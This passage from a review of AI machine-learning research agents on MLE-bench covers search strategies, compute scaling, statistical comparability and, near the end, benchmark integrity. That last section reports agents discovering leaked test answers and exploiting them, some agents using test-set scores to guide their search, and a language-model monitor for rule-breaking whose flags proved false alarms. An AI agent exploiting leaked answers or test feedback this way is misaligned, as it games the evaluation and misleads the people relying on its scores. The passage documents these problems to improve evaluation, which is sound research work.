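The size of the gaps is less certain, because the two omitted tasks account for 80% of the difference between the average scores of Autoresearch and AIRA. One task is to train an image classifier that reveals less about which pictures it was trained on. Autoresearch scored 0.575 on it and AIRA 0.011. The other is to teach a network new digits without making it forget old ones. Autoresearch scored 0.375 on that task and AIRA 0.072. Without these two tasks, AIRA is still last, but all six agents average between 0.143 and 0.165.

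Chance also affects how the top agents rank. The AI Scientist v2's three runs on the digit task improved accuracy by an average of 35 percentage points, but one run improved it by 73. Across all tasks, the spread between rounds implies a standard error of about 0.013 for The AI Scientist v2's overall score and 0.010 for Autoresearch's, so the 0.001 difference between their scores is too small to rank one above the other.

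The step limit may have hurt the tree searches too. AIRA made 32% of its validation gains in the second half of its runs, compared with 19% for Autoresearch, so longer runs might have narrowed the gap. Zou and colleagues also removed the agents' own code editors and several supporting tools, such as literature search. That makes the comparison a fairer test of strategy, but the scores don't show how well the complete agents would perform.

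### Where greedy search might win

Zou and colleagues propose that the best strategy depends on how common improvements are. If many small edits raise the score, a greedy agent can accumulate them without exploring uncertain alternatives. If most edits fail, the greedy agent gets stuck because it discards any change that doesn't help immediately. In that case, an agent that keeps several lines of work open has a better chance of finding an improvement that takes several changes to reach.

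To test this, they built AdaptiveSearch, an agent that begins exactly like Autoresearch and monitors its best validation score. If the score has risen by no more than 0.025 over the last 50 steps, the agent permanently switches to a broader search. It starts up to three branches from its best versions so far and works on them in turn. The opening idea in each branch must use a different mechanism, so changing a setting such as the learning rate doesn't count.

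They also split the tasks into nine with "dense" opportunities and nine with "sparse" ones. The averages below for each half are calculated from the published task scores, except those for AdaptiveSearch, which they report directly. An agent's win rate is the share of its head-to-head comparisons with the other six agents that it won.

| Agent | All tasks | Dense tasks | Sparse tasks | Win rate |
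|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveSearch | 0.208 | 0.345 | 0.071 | 58.6% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 0.193 | 0.318 | 0.067 | 56.2% |
| Autoresearch | 0.192 | 0.349 | 0.035 | 56.2% |
| AIDE | 0.178 | 0.300 | 0.056 | 49.4% |
| OpenEvolve | 0.151 | 0.239 | 0.062 | 52.8% |
| The AI Scientist v1 | 0.132 | 0.231 | 0.033 | 40.4% |
| AIRA | 0.132 | 0.219 | 0.044 | 28.4% |

The rankings fit the theory. Autoresearch ranks first on the dense tasks but sixth on the sparse ones, while AdaptiveSearch ranks in the top two on both.

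However, the measure behind the split doesn't match the idea it is supposed to capture. It is

density = Σ improvement / Σ (distance / greatest distance)

where both sums cover only the steps at which the code beat the starting method, and distance is how far the code had moved from its original version. Steps that failed don't enter the formula. It therefore measures how large the gains were for a given amount of change to the code, whereas the theory is about how often changes succeed. A task on which two edits in a hundred brought huge gains would count as dense.

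The measure also comes from the same runs it is meant to explain. The two tasks closest to the line between dense and sparse show why this matters. One, training an image classifier under a fixed privacy budget, counts as dense, even though Autoresearch improved the result by 0.054 and no other original agent improved it by more than 0.006. The other, recognising digits whose colours are misleading, counts as sparse, even though four agents improved the result by between 0.165 and 0.245 and Autoresearch by only 0.067. Much of Autoresearch's apparent weakness on the sparse tasks comes from the digit task. If the two tasks swapped categories, Autoresearch would rise from fifth to third among the original six agents on the sparse tasks.

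AdaptiveSearch is a better test because it has to decide when to switch during the run. Its lead of about 0.015 is still within the range that chance could produce with three rounds. It also differs from Autoresearch in more than the switch, since after branching it monitors how far and in how many directions its code has moved and receives advice on whether to go deeper or consolidate. That advice uses a constant for each task taken from the 324 earlier runs on the same tasks, so AdaptiveSearch had information the other agents lacked. A fairer test would use new tasks and include an agent that always switches at step 50, to show whether detecting stagnation is useful or a broad second half is enough.

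### What the correlations can support

Zou and colleagues also looked for habits that successful runs shared. They calculated the Spearman correlation between each of 12 measures of behaviour and the final test improvement. Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, on a scale from −1 to 1.

A run's final result correlated most strongly (0.78) with the average of its best score so far over the run. This is nearly true by definition, because a run that ends with a large improvement usually has a high average. Runs that beat the starting method sooner also tended to finish higher (−0.29). The correlations with two measures of exploration were much weaker. Runs did slightly better when their code moved further from the original (0.12) and when their changes were concentrated in fewer directions (−0.14). The variety of solutions and the number of tokens had almost no correlation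 with the result.

The weak correlations provide little evidence. The significance tests treat the 324 runs as independent, but the runs cover only 18 tasks, and scores vary far more between tasks than between agents. Every agent scored at least 0.79 on making a language model forget selected facts, and none scored above 0.014 on classifying objects across different styles of picture. A habit that happens to be common on easy tasks will seem to predict success. With 12 measures, one or two marginal results could also arise by chance.

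Neither exploration measure was significant on the dense or the sparse tasks when the researchers analysed them separately. When they analysed each agent separately, both were significant only for AIDE. The speed of the first improvement mattered on the dense tasks (−0.44) but not on the sparse ones (0.02). These findings suggest hypotheses for a larger experiment, but they don't show that making an agent explore further or in fewer directions would improve it.

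### More attempts, time and hardware in 2024

Researchers can also give an agent more resources without changing its strategy. Chan and colleagues tried this in the original MLE-bench experiments, using AIDE with models that are now long out of date.

They measured the value of repeated attempts by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a competition wins a medal. If c of an agent's n runs won medals, the estimate for that competition is

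pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. An agent with one medal in 16 runs has a pass@8 of 50%, because a random half of its runs includes the winning one half the time.

On average, o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt and in 34.1% with eight. GPT-4o needed six attempts to reach 17.0%. If o1-preview had had the same 16.9% chance in every competition, eight attempts would have won at least one medal in 77% of them. The actual figure was much lower because its medals were concentrated in competitions it could already solve fairly often, and more attempts did little for the rest. This measure, pass@k, assumes that someone can pick out the winning attempt afterwards, which an agent without test scores can't reliably do.

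More time helped modestly. GPT-4o's medal rate rose from 8.7% of attempts with 24 hours to 11.8% with 100 hours and a tenfold higher limit on the number of programs. The medal count sometimes fell during the longer runs because AIDE replaced a winning program with a worse one.

Adding GPUs made no clear difference to the medal rate, which was 9.1% without a GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two. The differences were within the margin of error. In the logs that Chan and colleagues read, the agent never tried to use the second GPU. They also noted that agents rarely mentioned how long their programs would take.

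### Eight GPUs and a shared population

AIRA2's scaffold takes advantage of extra compute by giving every worker its own GPU. Hambardzumyan and colleagues varied the number of workers on the 30 competitions of MLE-bench-30. They also tested eight workers without evolution, where each worker repeatedly writes a program from scratch and submits it, with no memory of the last attempt, and the agent picks the best of all the programs. Every version used Gemini 3 Pro and hidden evaluation, so unreliable self-reported scores can't explain the differences. The table shows mean percentile ranks.

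| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 GPUs | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8 GPUs, no evolution | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Moving from one GPU to eight added 15 points at 24 hours, far more than the standard errors of about 4 points. Nearly all the benefit came from the first four GPUs, and by 72 hours eight GPUs did no better than four.

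Without evolution, the agent on eight GPUs improved quickly at first but gained only about one point between 24 and 72 hours. It finished close to the agent that used evolution on a single GPU. Its gap to the full agent grew from 5 points at three hours to 11 at 72. This is good evidence that building on earlier programs matters, and matters more in longer runs.

AIRA2's comparison with the reduced version doesn't show which part of evolution is responsible for the gain, because the reduced version lost inheritance, crossover and all knowledge of earlier results together. Running eight workers that each improve their own programs without exchanging anything would show how much sharing adds. Choosing parents at random would test whether AIRA2's selection rule matters. Results from AIRA-dojo and FML-bench suggest that either experiment might show that a very simple policy captures most of the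 gain.

Eight GPUs also seemed to produce better results than one for the same total GPU-hours. After 24 GPU-hours, which is three hours on eight GPUs or a full day on one, eight GPUs were 3.1 points ahead. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that the lead grew to 5.2 points at 96 GPU-hours and 7.5 at 144. They suggest that parallel workers add variety because several can try different changes to the same parent before any of the results are known. The explanation is plausible, but the standard errors are large enough that at least the early lead could be due to chance.

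### A scaling law

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the mean percentile rank P from the number of workers N and the running time t:

P = 100 × g / (g + 1)

g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1)

For Gemini 3 Pro, the constants are α = 0.973, γ = 2.631 and β = 4.854. They match the published results if the logarithms are base 10 and time is in hours. For eight workers and 24 hours, the calculation is

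log(2.631 × 24 + 1) = log(64.1) = 1.807

log(4.854 × 8 + 1) = log(39.8) = 1.600

g = 0.973 × 1.807 × 1.600 = 2.81

P = 100 × 2.81 / 3.81 = 73.8

The observed value was 71.8. The formula comes within about 2 points of all nine results for one, four and eight GPUs in the table, but the close match is partly expected because these results were among the data used to fit it. The formula also does not capture the levelling-off between four and eight workers. At 72 hours it predicts that eight workers will score 3.6 points higher than four, but they scored half a point lower.

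In a harder test, the researchers used the formula to predict results that were not used to fit it. They switched to Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept β, and estimated the other two constants from runs with one and two workers (α = 2.673, γ = 0.481). They then predicted the results for eight workers, with a typical error of 3.6 points. The formula gives 62 at three hours, 82 at 24 and 87 at 72, while the observed values were 71.7, 81.5 and 83.1. Because it is accurate at 24 hours but too low at three and too high at 72, anyone using it to decide whether to extend a run would overestimate the gain.

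The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed budget of C GPU-hours:

N = √(γC / β)

With 24 GPU-hours, the best split is about four workers for six hours each, with a predicted percentile rank of 61. One worker for 24 hours would reach 57, and eight for three hours would reach 60, so the exact split matters little. If the budget doubles, the best number of workers grows by a factor of about 1.4.

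The formula assumes that performance approaches 100 with unlimited resources. By its estimate, Gemini 3 Pro would need roughly 95,000 GPU-hours per attempt to reach an average of 90, about 160 times the largest budget tested. The formula isn't reliable that far beyond the tested range, but the estimate illustrates how quickly returns diminish.

### What the gains cost

Running eight GPUs for 72 hours, three times on each of the 30 competitions, takes 51,840 GPU-hours, before counting the cost of the language model. The medal counts show what the extra computing bought:

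| GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours per attempt | Medals in 90 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 37 |
| 4 | 24 | 96 | 50 |
| 8 | 24 | 192 | 52 |
| 8 | 72 | 576 | 55 |

Going from one GPU to four took about 500 GPU-hours per additional medal. Extending the eight-GPU runs from one day to three took more than 11,000 GPU-hours per additional medal, and a difference of three medals could easily be chance. Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge that they designed AIRA2 for large compute budgets and that it may be a poor choice for short runs or a single GPU.

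A better backbone model can save much of this computing. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, AIRA2 reached a percentile rank of 71.7 in three hours, almost the same as it reached in 24 hours with Gemini 3 Pro on the same eight GPUs. The older AIRA-dojo agent also did better with a newer model. Chen and colleagues, who developed MARS, ran AIRA-dojo on the 15 high-complexity competitions. In 45 attempts with each model, it won nine medals and made 37 valid submissions with Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 14 medals and 44 valid submissions with Gemini 3 Pro.

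However, the best model can depend on the budget. When Zou and colleagues ran Autoresearch with three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved the largest average improvement, GPT-5.4 used the fewest tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 found its best solutions soonest. GPT-5.4 made many of its gains late in the 100 steps, so a developer who stopped the runs early would have underrated it.

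## MLE-bench scores from 2024 to 2026 and how far they can be compared

In October 2024, the best agent on MLE-bench won medals in about one in six attempts. By November 2026, the highest published rate was about three in four. The table shows the main steps. It combines leaderboard scores reproduced in *ScienceFlow* with newer results from the developers' own papers.

| Date | Agent | Backbone model | Hours per task | Medal rate, all 75 tasks |
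|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | 17.1% |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 24 | 31.6% |
| December 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 24 | 56.4% |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 61.3% |
| June 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 65.3% |
| August 2026 | ScienceFlow | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 70.2% |
| November 2026 | Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 24 | 70.7% |
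| November 2026 | Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 48 | 76.0% |

AIDE's score is 17.1% on the leaderboard and 16.9% in Chan and colleagues' paper. The table leaves out agents that used leaked test labels, such as Disarray, which scored 77.8% in February 2026. Chen and colleagues, who built Pro² Agent, also list a score of 70.7% for AIBuildAI-2, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7. Jin and colleagues report that Microsoft's Arbor won medals on 18 of the 22 Lite tasks with Gemini 3 Flash and 19 with GPT-5.5.

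None of these agents uses a model as recent as Claude Fable 5, which Chen and colleagues include in their results on a different benchmark, so the table probably understates what agents can do now.

OpenAI has promised a second version of MLE-bench that fixes known faults in the tasks. It does not seem to have appeared by November 2026, since recent papers still report scores on the original 75 tasks and researchers still fix faulty tasks themselves. *ScienceFlow* used a corrected test set for one speech-recognition task and won a medal on it. That correction could account for up to 1.3 points of its lead over agents that attempted the faulty version.

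### Where progress is slowest

| Agent | Low complexity (22 tasks) | Medium (38) | High (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, o1-preview | 35.9% | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| AIRA-dojo, o3 | 55.0% | 22.0% | 21.7% |
| ML-Master 2.0 | 75.8% | 50.9% | 42.2% |
| MLEvolve, Gemini 3 Pro | 80.3% | 57.9% | 42.2% |
| MLEvolve, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.3% | 64.0% | 46.7% |
| ScienceFlow | 80.3% | 74.6% | 44.4% |

Most of the recent progress is on medium-complexity tasks. ML-Master 2.0 won 58 medals in 114 attempts at them, and ScienceFlow won 85. On high-complexity tasks, ML-Master 2.0 won 19 medals in 45 attempts, and ScienceFlow won 20. Scores on low-complexity tasks have also levelled off. ScienceFlow, PiEvolve, MLEvolve with either model and two other agents each won 53 medals in 66 attempts.

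ScienceFlow's results for individual tasks suggest why. Its three runs won 158 of a possible 162 medals on 54 tasks and none on the other 21. Eight of those 21 are high-complexity tasks, including finding breast cancer in X-rays, reading chemical structures from images and detecting ink in the Vesuvius scrolls. Extra attempts would therefore help it very little. Counting a task as solved if any of the three runs won a medal raises its score only from 70.2% to 72.0%, whereas eight attempts doubled o1-preview's score in 2024.

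Tasks that ScienceFlow can solve have become cheap to solve. On Spooky Author Identification, it reached an average loss of 0.28. It took an average of 3.7 hours to produce a medal-winning program, by which time it had spent about $0.23 on the language model, excluding GPU costs.

### Different models, machines and hours

The scores show that agents have improved greatly, but they are a poor guide to which design is best. ML-Master 2.0 had two RTX 4090s instead of the standard A10 GPU, Pro² Agent had an A100, MLEvolve had an H200, which is far more powerful than the A10, and ScienceFlow could use up to two GPUs. Chen and colleagues say their table of published systems provides context and is not a controlled comparison.

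The time limit can affect scores substantially. Using the same model, PiEvolve had a medal rate of 52.0% with 12 hours per task and 61.3% with 24. Both figures count missing runs as failures, so the true rates may be higher. ScienceFlow had won medals on 35 tasks after four hours and on 54 after 24. MLEvolve's 65.3% in 12 hours may therefore be stronger than its place in the table suggests.

The number of GPUs also matters. *ScienceFlow* estimates that its medal rate would have been 63.6% with one GPU per task, which is lower than MLEvolve's. This estimate is probably too low, because it matches the result of counting the six medal-winning tasks that used two GPUs as failures, and the agent might have won some of those medals with one GPU.

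Few developers rerun their competitors' agents. *MLEvolve*, for example, takes other agents' scores from the leaderboard or from their papers. Copying scores can also introduce mistakes. *ScienceFlow* credits a score of 59.6% to Famou-Agent in its main table, but its full list gives that score to Famou-Agent 2.0 and 43.6% to the original. *Praxist* (2026) instead compares only versions that its developers ran on the same pool of hardware. It declines to compare its results with the public leaderboard because those entries follow different conventions.

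### What a newer model contributes

MLEvolve's two scores give a rough idea of the backbone model's contribution. Under the same time limit, it won 138 medals with Gemini 3 Pro and 147 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 225 attempts each, a rise of four percentage points. All nine extra medals came from medium- and high-complexity tasks. The developers may also have changed the scaffold in the four months between the two results, so the newer model may not account for the whole gain.

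Hambardzumyan and colleagues made the same switch in AIRA2 and kept the scaffold and the eight GPUs unchanged. On MLE-bench-30, the medal rate after 24 hours rose from 57.8% to 72.2%, a gain of 14 points, compared with about six for MLEvolve on its medium and high tasks. The task sets differ, but the comparison suggests that how much a better model helps depends on the agent around it.

Changes to the scaffold can raise scores more than a new model can. Famou-Agent, the leaderboard's name for Baidu's FM Agent, went from 43.6% to 59.6% between its first and second versions, both using Gemini 2.5 Pro. Moving the second version to Gemini 3 Pro added another five points. Baidu has not released the code, so outsiders can't tell which changes produced the 16-point gain.

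Brilliantov and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of scaffolds. They gave several published agents the same model, one A100 and 24 hours per task on 30 MLE-bench tasks, after repairing the faulty ones. They compared these agents with Malena, their own simple coding agent, which works in a single long session where the model reads files, writes code and runs commands. Malena adds a few tools for submitting predictions, checking the remaining time and running jobs in the background. With GLM 5.2, Malena won medals in 62.5% of attempts, while the best of the published agents tested with that model, which included MLEvolve, won them in 47.1%.

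This is good evidence that a high place on the leaderboard doesn't guarantee success with another model on another machine, but weaker evidence that elaborate scaffolds are useless. Brilliantov and colleagues knew their own agent best, although they fixed bugs in the others and tried different settings for them. The result also depended on the model. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, MLEvolve had a higher average than Malena, though the margins of error overlapped.

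Chen and colleagues' controlled experiment on the Lite tasks gives more support to scaffolds. They compared Pro² Agent with a version that used the same models and could look up methods on the web, but did not organise what it found around the problems limiting performance. After five programs, the full agent had won medals in 66.7% of attempts and the simpler version in 36.4%. But a comparison after a fixed number of programs mainly measures how quickly an agent makes early progress, and a simpler agent might catch up over a full day.

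### When the metric reverses the ranking

Which of two agents ranks higher can depend on the metric, even when the tasks and time limit are the same. Hambardzumyan and colleagues compare AIRA2 with CobraAgent on MLE-bench-30 after 24 hours. AIRA2 uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, and CobraAgent uses a mixture of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash.

| Measure | CobraAgent | AIRA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Any medal | 78.9% | 72.2% |
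| Silver or gold | 53.3% | 65.6% |
| Gold | 16.7% | 41.1% |
| Mean percentile rank | 72.7 | 81.5 |

In 90 attempts each, CobraAgent won 71 medals and AIRA2 won 65, but AIRA2 won 37 golds to CobraAgent's 15. AIRA2's percentile rank was nine points higher, partly because CobraAgent evidently did much worse when it missed a medal. The extra golds can't explain the whole gap, because moving from bronze to gold in a large contest adds at most ten points. If both agents' medal-winning submissions beat 90% of entrants on average, CobraAgent's other 19 attempts would have beaten only about 8%, and AIRA2's other 25 about 59%. The true averages depend on the sizes of the contests.

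Hambardzumyan and colleagues use percentile rank as their main metric. It favours their agent, AIRA2, but their reason for using it is sound, since it also measures progress that falls short of a medal. Ko and colleagues also base their main conclusions on percentile rank. CobraAgent is still the better choice for someone who only needs a bronze, especially as it used one GPU to AIRA2's eight.

On the full benchmark, the ranking also reverses when only gold medals are counted. Pro² Agent has the highest medal rate in the table at the start of this section, but it won gold on only 19 of the 75 tasks in its 48-hour run. MLEvolve averaged 26 golds per run in a quarter of the time. Chen and colleagues accept that their agent's strength is in winning bronze and silver medals on tasks where earlier agents were not competitive. The extra day raised its medal count from 53 to 57 but brought no broad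 improvement, since the number of tasks on which it beat the median entrant stayed at 63.

### What the standard errors leave out

MLE-bench results usually come with a standard error from three runs, which is the standard deviation of the three medal rates divided by √3. ScienceFlow's runs won 54, 53 and 51 medals, which gives a mean of 70.2% and a standard error of 1.2 points.

Three runs are too few for this number to measure the spread well. The usual 95% interval for a mean of three runs extends 4.3 standard errors on either side, so ScienceFlow's is roughly 65% to 75%. MLEvolve's standard error of zero on the high-complexity tasks means only that it won the same number of medals in all three runs.

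A standard error across runs also ignores the choice of tasks. For an agent called Operand Quant, *Operand Quant* (2025) gives a medal rate of 39.6% with a margin of 5.65 points. The leaderboard has the same medal rate with a margin of 0.44. Both can be correct. The smaller figure describes how much the result varies when the agent repeats the same 75 tasks. The larger one matches the error one gets by treating the tasks as a random sample from many possible competitions:

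√(0.396 × 0.604 / 75) = 0.056

The same formula gives an error of 5.3 points for ScienceFlow. This error is more relevant for predicting how often ScienceFlow would win medals in 75 new competitions of the same kind. It is too large for comparing two agents on the existing 75 tasks, because both agents face the same easy and hard tasks.

Both kinds of error can appear in the same table. Hambardzumyan and colleagues give AIRA2's medal rate a margin of 4.7 points and CobraAgent's a margin of 1.1. AIRA2's figure matches the formula above applied to 90 attempts, while CobraAgent's matches the spread between three runs. The difference in margins is therefore not evidence that CobraAgent is four times as consistent.

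Pro² Agent's scores have no standard error because Chen and colleagues ran it once at each time limit. Its 53 medals in 24 hours fall within the range of ScienceFlow's three runs, so there is no good reason to rank either agent above the other. The four additional medals Pro² Agent won when given a second day could also be partly luck.

### Fifty-two runs of the same agent

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) measured how much an agent's results vary on one task, improving a program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The score was AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. The starting program scored 0.715 on a million flights that the agents never saw.

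The main experiment combined three coding agents with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times under the same settings. After excluding ten runs that broke the task's data rules, the standard deviation of scores within a typical pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 difference between the averages of the best and worst pairings. Almost all of the variation came from the agents making different choices in each run, since retraining a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002.

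With so much variation, three runs are a weak test. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared pairings on the same model using every possible set of three runs from each, the pairing with the lower true average came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. A coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time. They estimate the number of runs each agent needs as

n = 16 × s² / d²

where s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For the largest difference between two agents on the same model, 0.0053, it gives about 66 runs each.

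These figures come from a single task and are too pessimistic for the full MLE-bench, where averaging over 75 tasks cancels much of the noise. ScienceFlow's medal rate had a standard deviation of two points between runs. If other agents vary about as much, the formula implies that three runs of each agent are enough to detect a five-point difference, such as the one between ScienceFlow and MLEvolve. Distinguishing 70.2% from 70.7% would take more than 300 runs of the full benchmark per agent. Comparisons on a handful of tasks are much closer to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's situation.

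They also found that the agents' ranking depended on the model. OpenCode had the highest average with one model, and another agent, pi, had the highest with the other. In another experiment, moving to a larger model raised pi's average by 0.0152, more than twice the gain of either other agent. They noticed the pattern only after collecting the data, so it needs to be tested again, but it is consistent with the unequal gains of AIRA2 and MLEvolve from the same new model.

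### Pass or fail, or a graded score

A medal is a pass/fail result. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) argue in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that pass/fail scoring often makes a benchmark seem exhausted too early. A single pass or fail per task gives little information, so agents of similar ability are hard to separate. Pass/fail scoring also gives no credit for exceeding the threshold, so agents that all pass look equal even if some are far better.

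Dong and colleagues demonstrate the effect on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests. Its official score divides the ten best models into three groups that differ by more than chance. When they rescored the same runs by whether each beat the median human, all ten models fell into one group.

Raising the pass threshold to the contest winner's score didn't solve the problem. It separated the newer models into two groups, but 89% of the older models scored zero on every contest.

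Dong and colleagues propose a graded score. For Kaggle metrics, it is

s = (J − B) / (G − B)

where J is the agent's result, B is a baseline and G is a strong human reference. They raise negative values to 0, lower values above 3 to 3, and average over tasks. For quantities such as running time, they use the logarithms of J/B and G/B instead, so that doubling the speed always earns the same credit on a given task. On MLE-bench, the baseline is the median human submission and the reference is a gold medal. If the median loss on a text task were 0.45 and gold required 0.15, a loss of 0.30 would score 0.5 and a loss of 0.05 would score 1.33.

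On MLE-bench itself, this graded score separated the top agents less clearly than medals did. Using released runs of 27 agents, Dong and colleagues found that medals divided the top ten into four distinct groups, while the graded score divided them into three. They also calculated an index that is near 0 when the top five are clearly separated and near 1 when they are effectively tied. It was 0.10 for medals and 0.73 for the graded score.

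They blame the extreme values that Kaggle metrics can produce. If the median accuracy in a crowded contest is 0.990 and gold requires 0.991, an accuracy of 0.993 earns the maximum of 3 points, as much as three golds elsewhere. The extra credit above gold also rarely applied, since only 10.8% of the runs beat that standard. Because every result below the median scores zero, the graded score misses progress on hard tasks that percentile rank detects well.

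Medals therefore still separated the leading agents in that sample. They will become less useful if more agents, like ScienceFlow, win medals almost every time on the same 54 tasks and never on the rest. Differences between such agents would depend on a few unsolved tasks and on how far each agent exceeds the medal thresholds, a margin the medal rate does not measure.

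## Leaked labels, memorised competitions and rule-breaking

An agent can earn a medal on MLE-bench without training a good model if the task's files contain the answers, its backbone model has memorised the competition, or the agent breaks the rules. These problems can give an agent medals it doesn't deserve, whereas noise in validation scores mostly reduces the number it wins.

### Faulty tasks

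The benchmark's maintainers keep a public list of known faults, which covers 11 of the 75 competitions:

| Fault | Competitions |
|---|---|
| Files reveal the test answers | Gesture recognition, smartphone positioning, kidney segmentation, Random Acts of Pizza |
| Top and median human scores are nearly equal | Toxic comments, two contests from Kaggle's Tabular Playground series |
| Errors in the prepared data | Speech recognition, magnetic interactions between atoms, catheter placement, neutrino detection |

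Some of these faults make a task harder. In the task on atoms, a file that should describe every molecule leaves out those in the test set. The speech task is harder because its test set contains many more labels than it should, but also easier because the test set includes speakers from the training data, whose voices a model has already learned. Five of the 11 faulty competitions are in MLE-bench Lite, where they make up nearly a quarter of the tasks.

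MLE-bench introduced the smartphone leak when it rebuilt the test set from the training data, which includes a file that gives away the phone's position. Kaggle's original test folder has no such file. EdanToledo, in *[Issue] Google Smartphone Decimeter Challenge 2022*, reported that the file allows a perfect score, far ahead of any human entrant, and that an agent had found the problem. An agent called Operand Quant also found the leak in the gesture task, and its developers published logs of it discovering the answers and using them.

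An agent can also use a leak by accident. In Random Acts of Pizza, entrants predict whether a request for a free pizza will succeed, and one column of the data reveals the outcome. A program that feeds every column into its model may use the leak even if the backbone model's output never mentions it. Medals on this task are therefore doubtful even for agents whose developers reported no leakage.

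The maintainers have postponed repairs because changing the tasks would make new scores incomparable with old ones. Until the tasks are repaired, they ask developers to include the faulty ones in their overall scores.

### Test scores in the search

The leaderboard marks an entry when its developers say that their agent used leaked test labels. Two entries from February 2026 carry this mark: Disarray, with a medal rate of 77.8%, and LoongFlow, with 62.7%.

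The four known leaks can't explain most of Disarray's lead. Four of 75 tasks are worth at most 5.3 percentage points, but Disarray was 15 points ahead of LoongFlow and 16 ahead of MLEvolve, which has no mark. In 225 attempts each, Disarray won 175 medals and MLEvolve won 138. The leaking tasks account for only 12 of those attempts, so at least 25 of Disarray's 37 extra medals came from other tasks. Disarray also won 13 more medals than MLEvolve on the high-complexity tasks, and at most one of those tasks has a known leak.

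A more likely explanation is that Disarray used test scores to guide its search. Its developers disclosed that they used feedback from the test set but have not released code that would show how. Disarray also combined four strong backbone models, which may explain some of its lead.

LoongFlow's use of test scores is better documented. In *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*, the user hundredwz (2026) submitted its score on behalf of its developers. Another user objected that LoongFlow graded every candidate against the test answers and used the result to guide its evolutionary search. The critic argued that such a score measures "search efficiency over a leaked answer key" instead of how well the programs work on new data. A third user pointed out that nobody can check whether entries without public code do the same. The maintainers accepted the entry, then added a disclaimer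 about leakage and later moved both marked agents to a separate table.

In Toledo and colleagues' experiments, searching with test scores raised medal rates on the Lite tasks by 9.4 to 16.6 percentage points. If the effect is similar on all 75 tasks, it could account for most of Disarray's lead, and LoongFlow's 62.7% would have been about 46% to 53% without it.

The marks probably miss some cases. KAPSO's leaderboard entry has no mark, although its developers disclose that the agent stops as soon as the benchmark's grader reports a medal, so it can't lose that medal by choosing the wrong program at the end. A public review of the entries' source code in 2026 reported that the MLE-bench example published with Baidu's FM Agent also used test scores and medals to rank candidates. The FM Agent team had said that its agent received feedback only from a separate validation set. The example may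 differ from the code behind the leaderboard scores, so the dispute is unresolved. The same review found complete code for only 15 of the 28 entries on the main leaderboard.

The maintainers stopped accepting submissions on 24 April 2026. The next month, warlockee (2026) submitted a score for another agent in *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*. The submission included a new declaration that the agent's scaffold reveals nothing from the test set during a run. This should discourage accidental misuse, but the declaration's reliability depends on the developer who makes it.

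### What the backbone model may remember

The competitions in MLE-bench and many of their winning solutions are public. Most of the test answers are public too, because Chan and colleagues took most of their new test sets from Kaggle's public training data. A model may also know some answers from other sources. For example, the sentences in the spooky-author task come from famous books, so a language model could recognise a passage by Poe without training anything. The rules forbid this, but enforcing them requires someone to check how the agent produced its predictions.

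Memorisation of whole datasets is a realistic concern. In early experiments, Chan and colleagues showed GPT-4's base model the first few rows of Kaggle's well-known Titanic dataset, which is not from one of MLE-bench's 75 competitions, and the model could reproduce several more. In 2024 they ran several tests for the effects of memorisation and cheating.

Chan and colleagues first measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition. A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, and it tends to give higher probabilities to texts it saw in training. They averaged these probabilities over the competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, which usually describe winning solutions. GPT-4o did no better on the most familiar competitions. This is some evidence that memorisation did not raise its scores, but well-known competitions may also be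 harder to win, which could hide a benefit from memory.

MLE-bench then tested versions of all 75 task descriptions rewritten to remove the competition's name, any mention of Kaggle and other unnecessary text. GPT-4o with AIDE won medals in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones. The standard errors were 0.6 and 1.0 points, so the experiment could have missed a drop of about 2.4 points, more than a quarter of GPT-4o's medals. Rewriting the description also doesn't disguise the data, so a model can still recognise a contest from, for example, sentences labelled Poe, Lovecraft and Shelley.

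MLE-bench checked for copied code by comparing each medal-winning program with the top 50 public notebooks for its competition. It used Dolos, a tool that ignores variable and function names and measures how many short sequences of code two programs share. No program reached the 60% similarity that would have triggered a manual review.

Another tool used a language model to look for rule-breaking in the logs and code of the medal-winning attempts. It flagged 14.1% of those by o1-preview with AIDE for writing predictions by hand, but human reviewers judged every flag a false alarm. A detector with so many false alarms is useful only if people check its flags, and the reviewers would not have seen violations that it missed.

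None of these tests can detect an agent that remembers the winning strategy and writes its own code to implement it. If the training data includes a discussion post about which image network won a contest, the model can choose that network.

The results also apply to models from 2024, and Chan and colleagues make no guarantees about later ones, which have had more chances to see the answers. For example, hundredwz links to the programs that won LoongFlow's medals, so any model trained on public code since then may have seen solutions to the benchmark itself.

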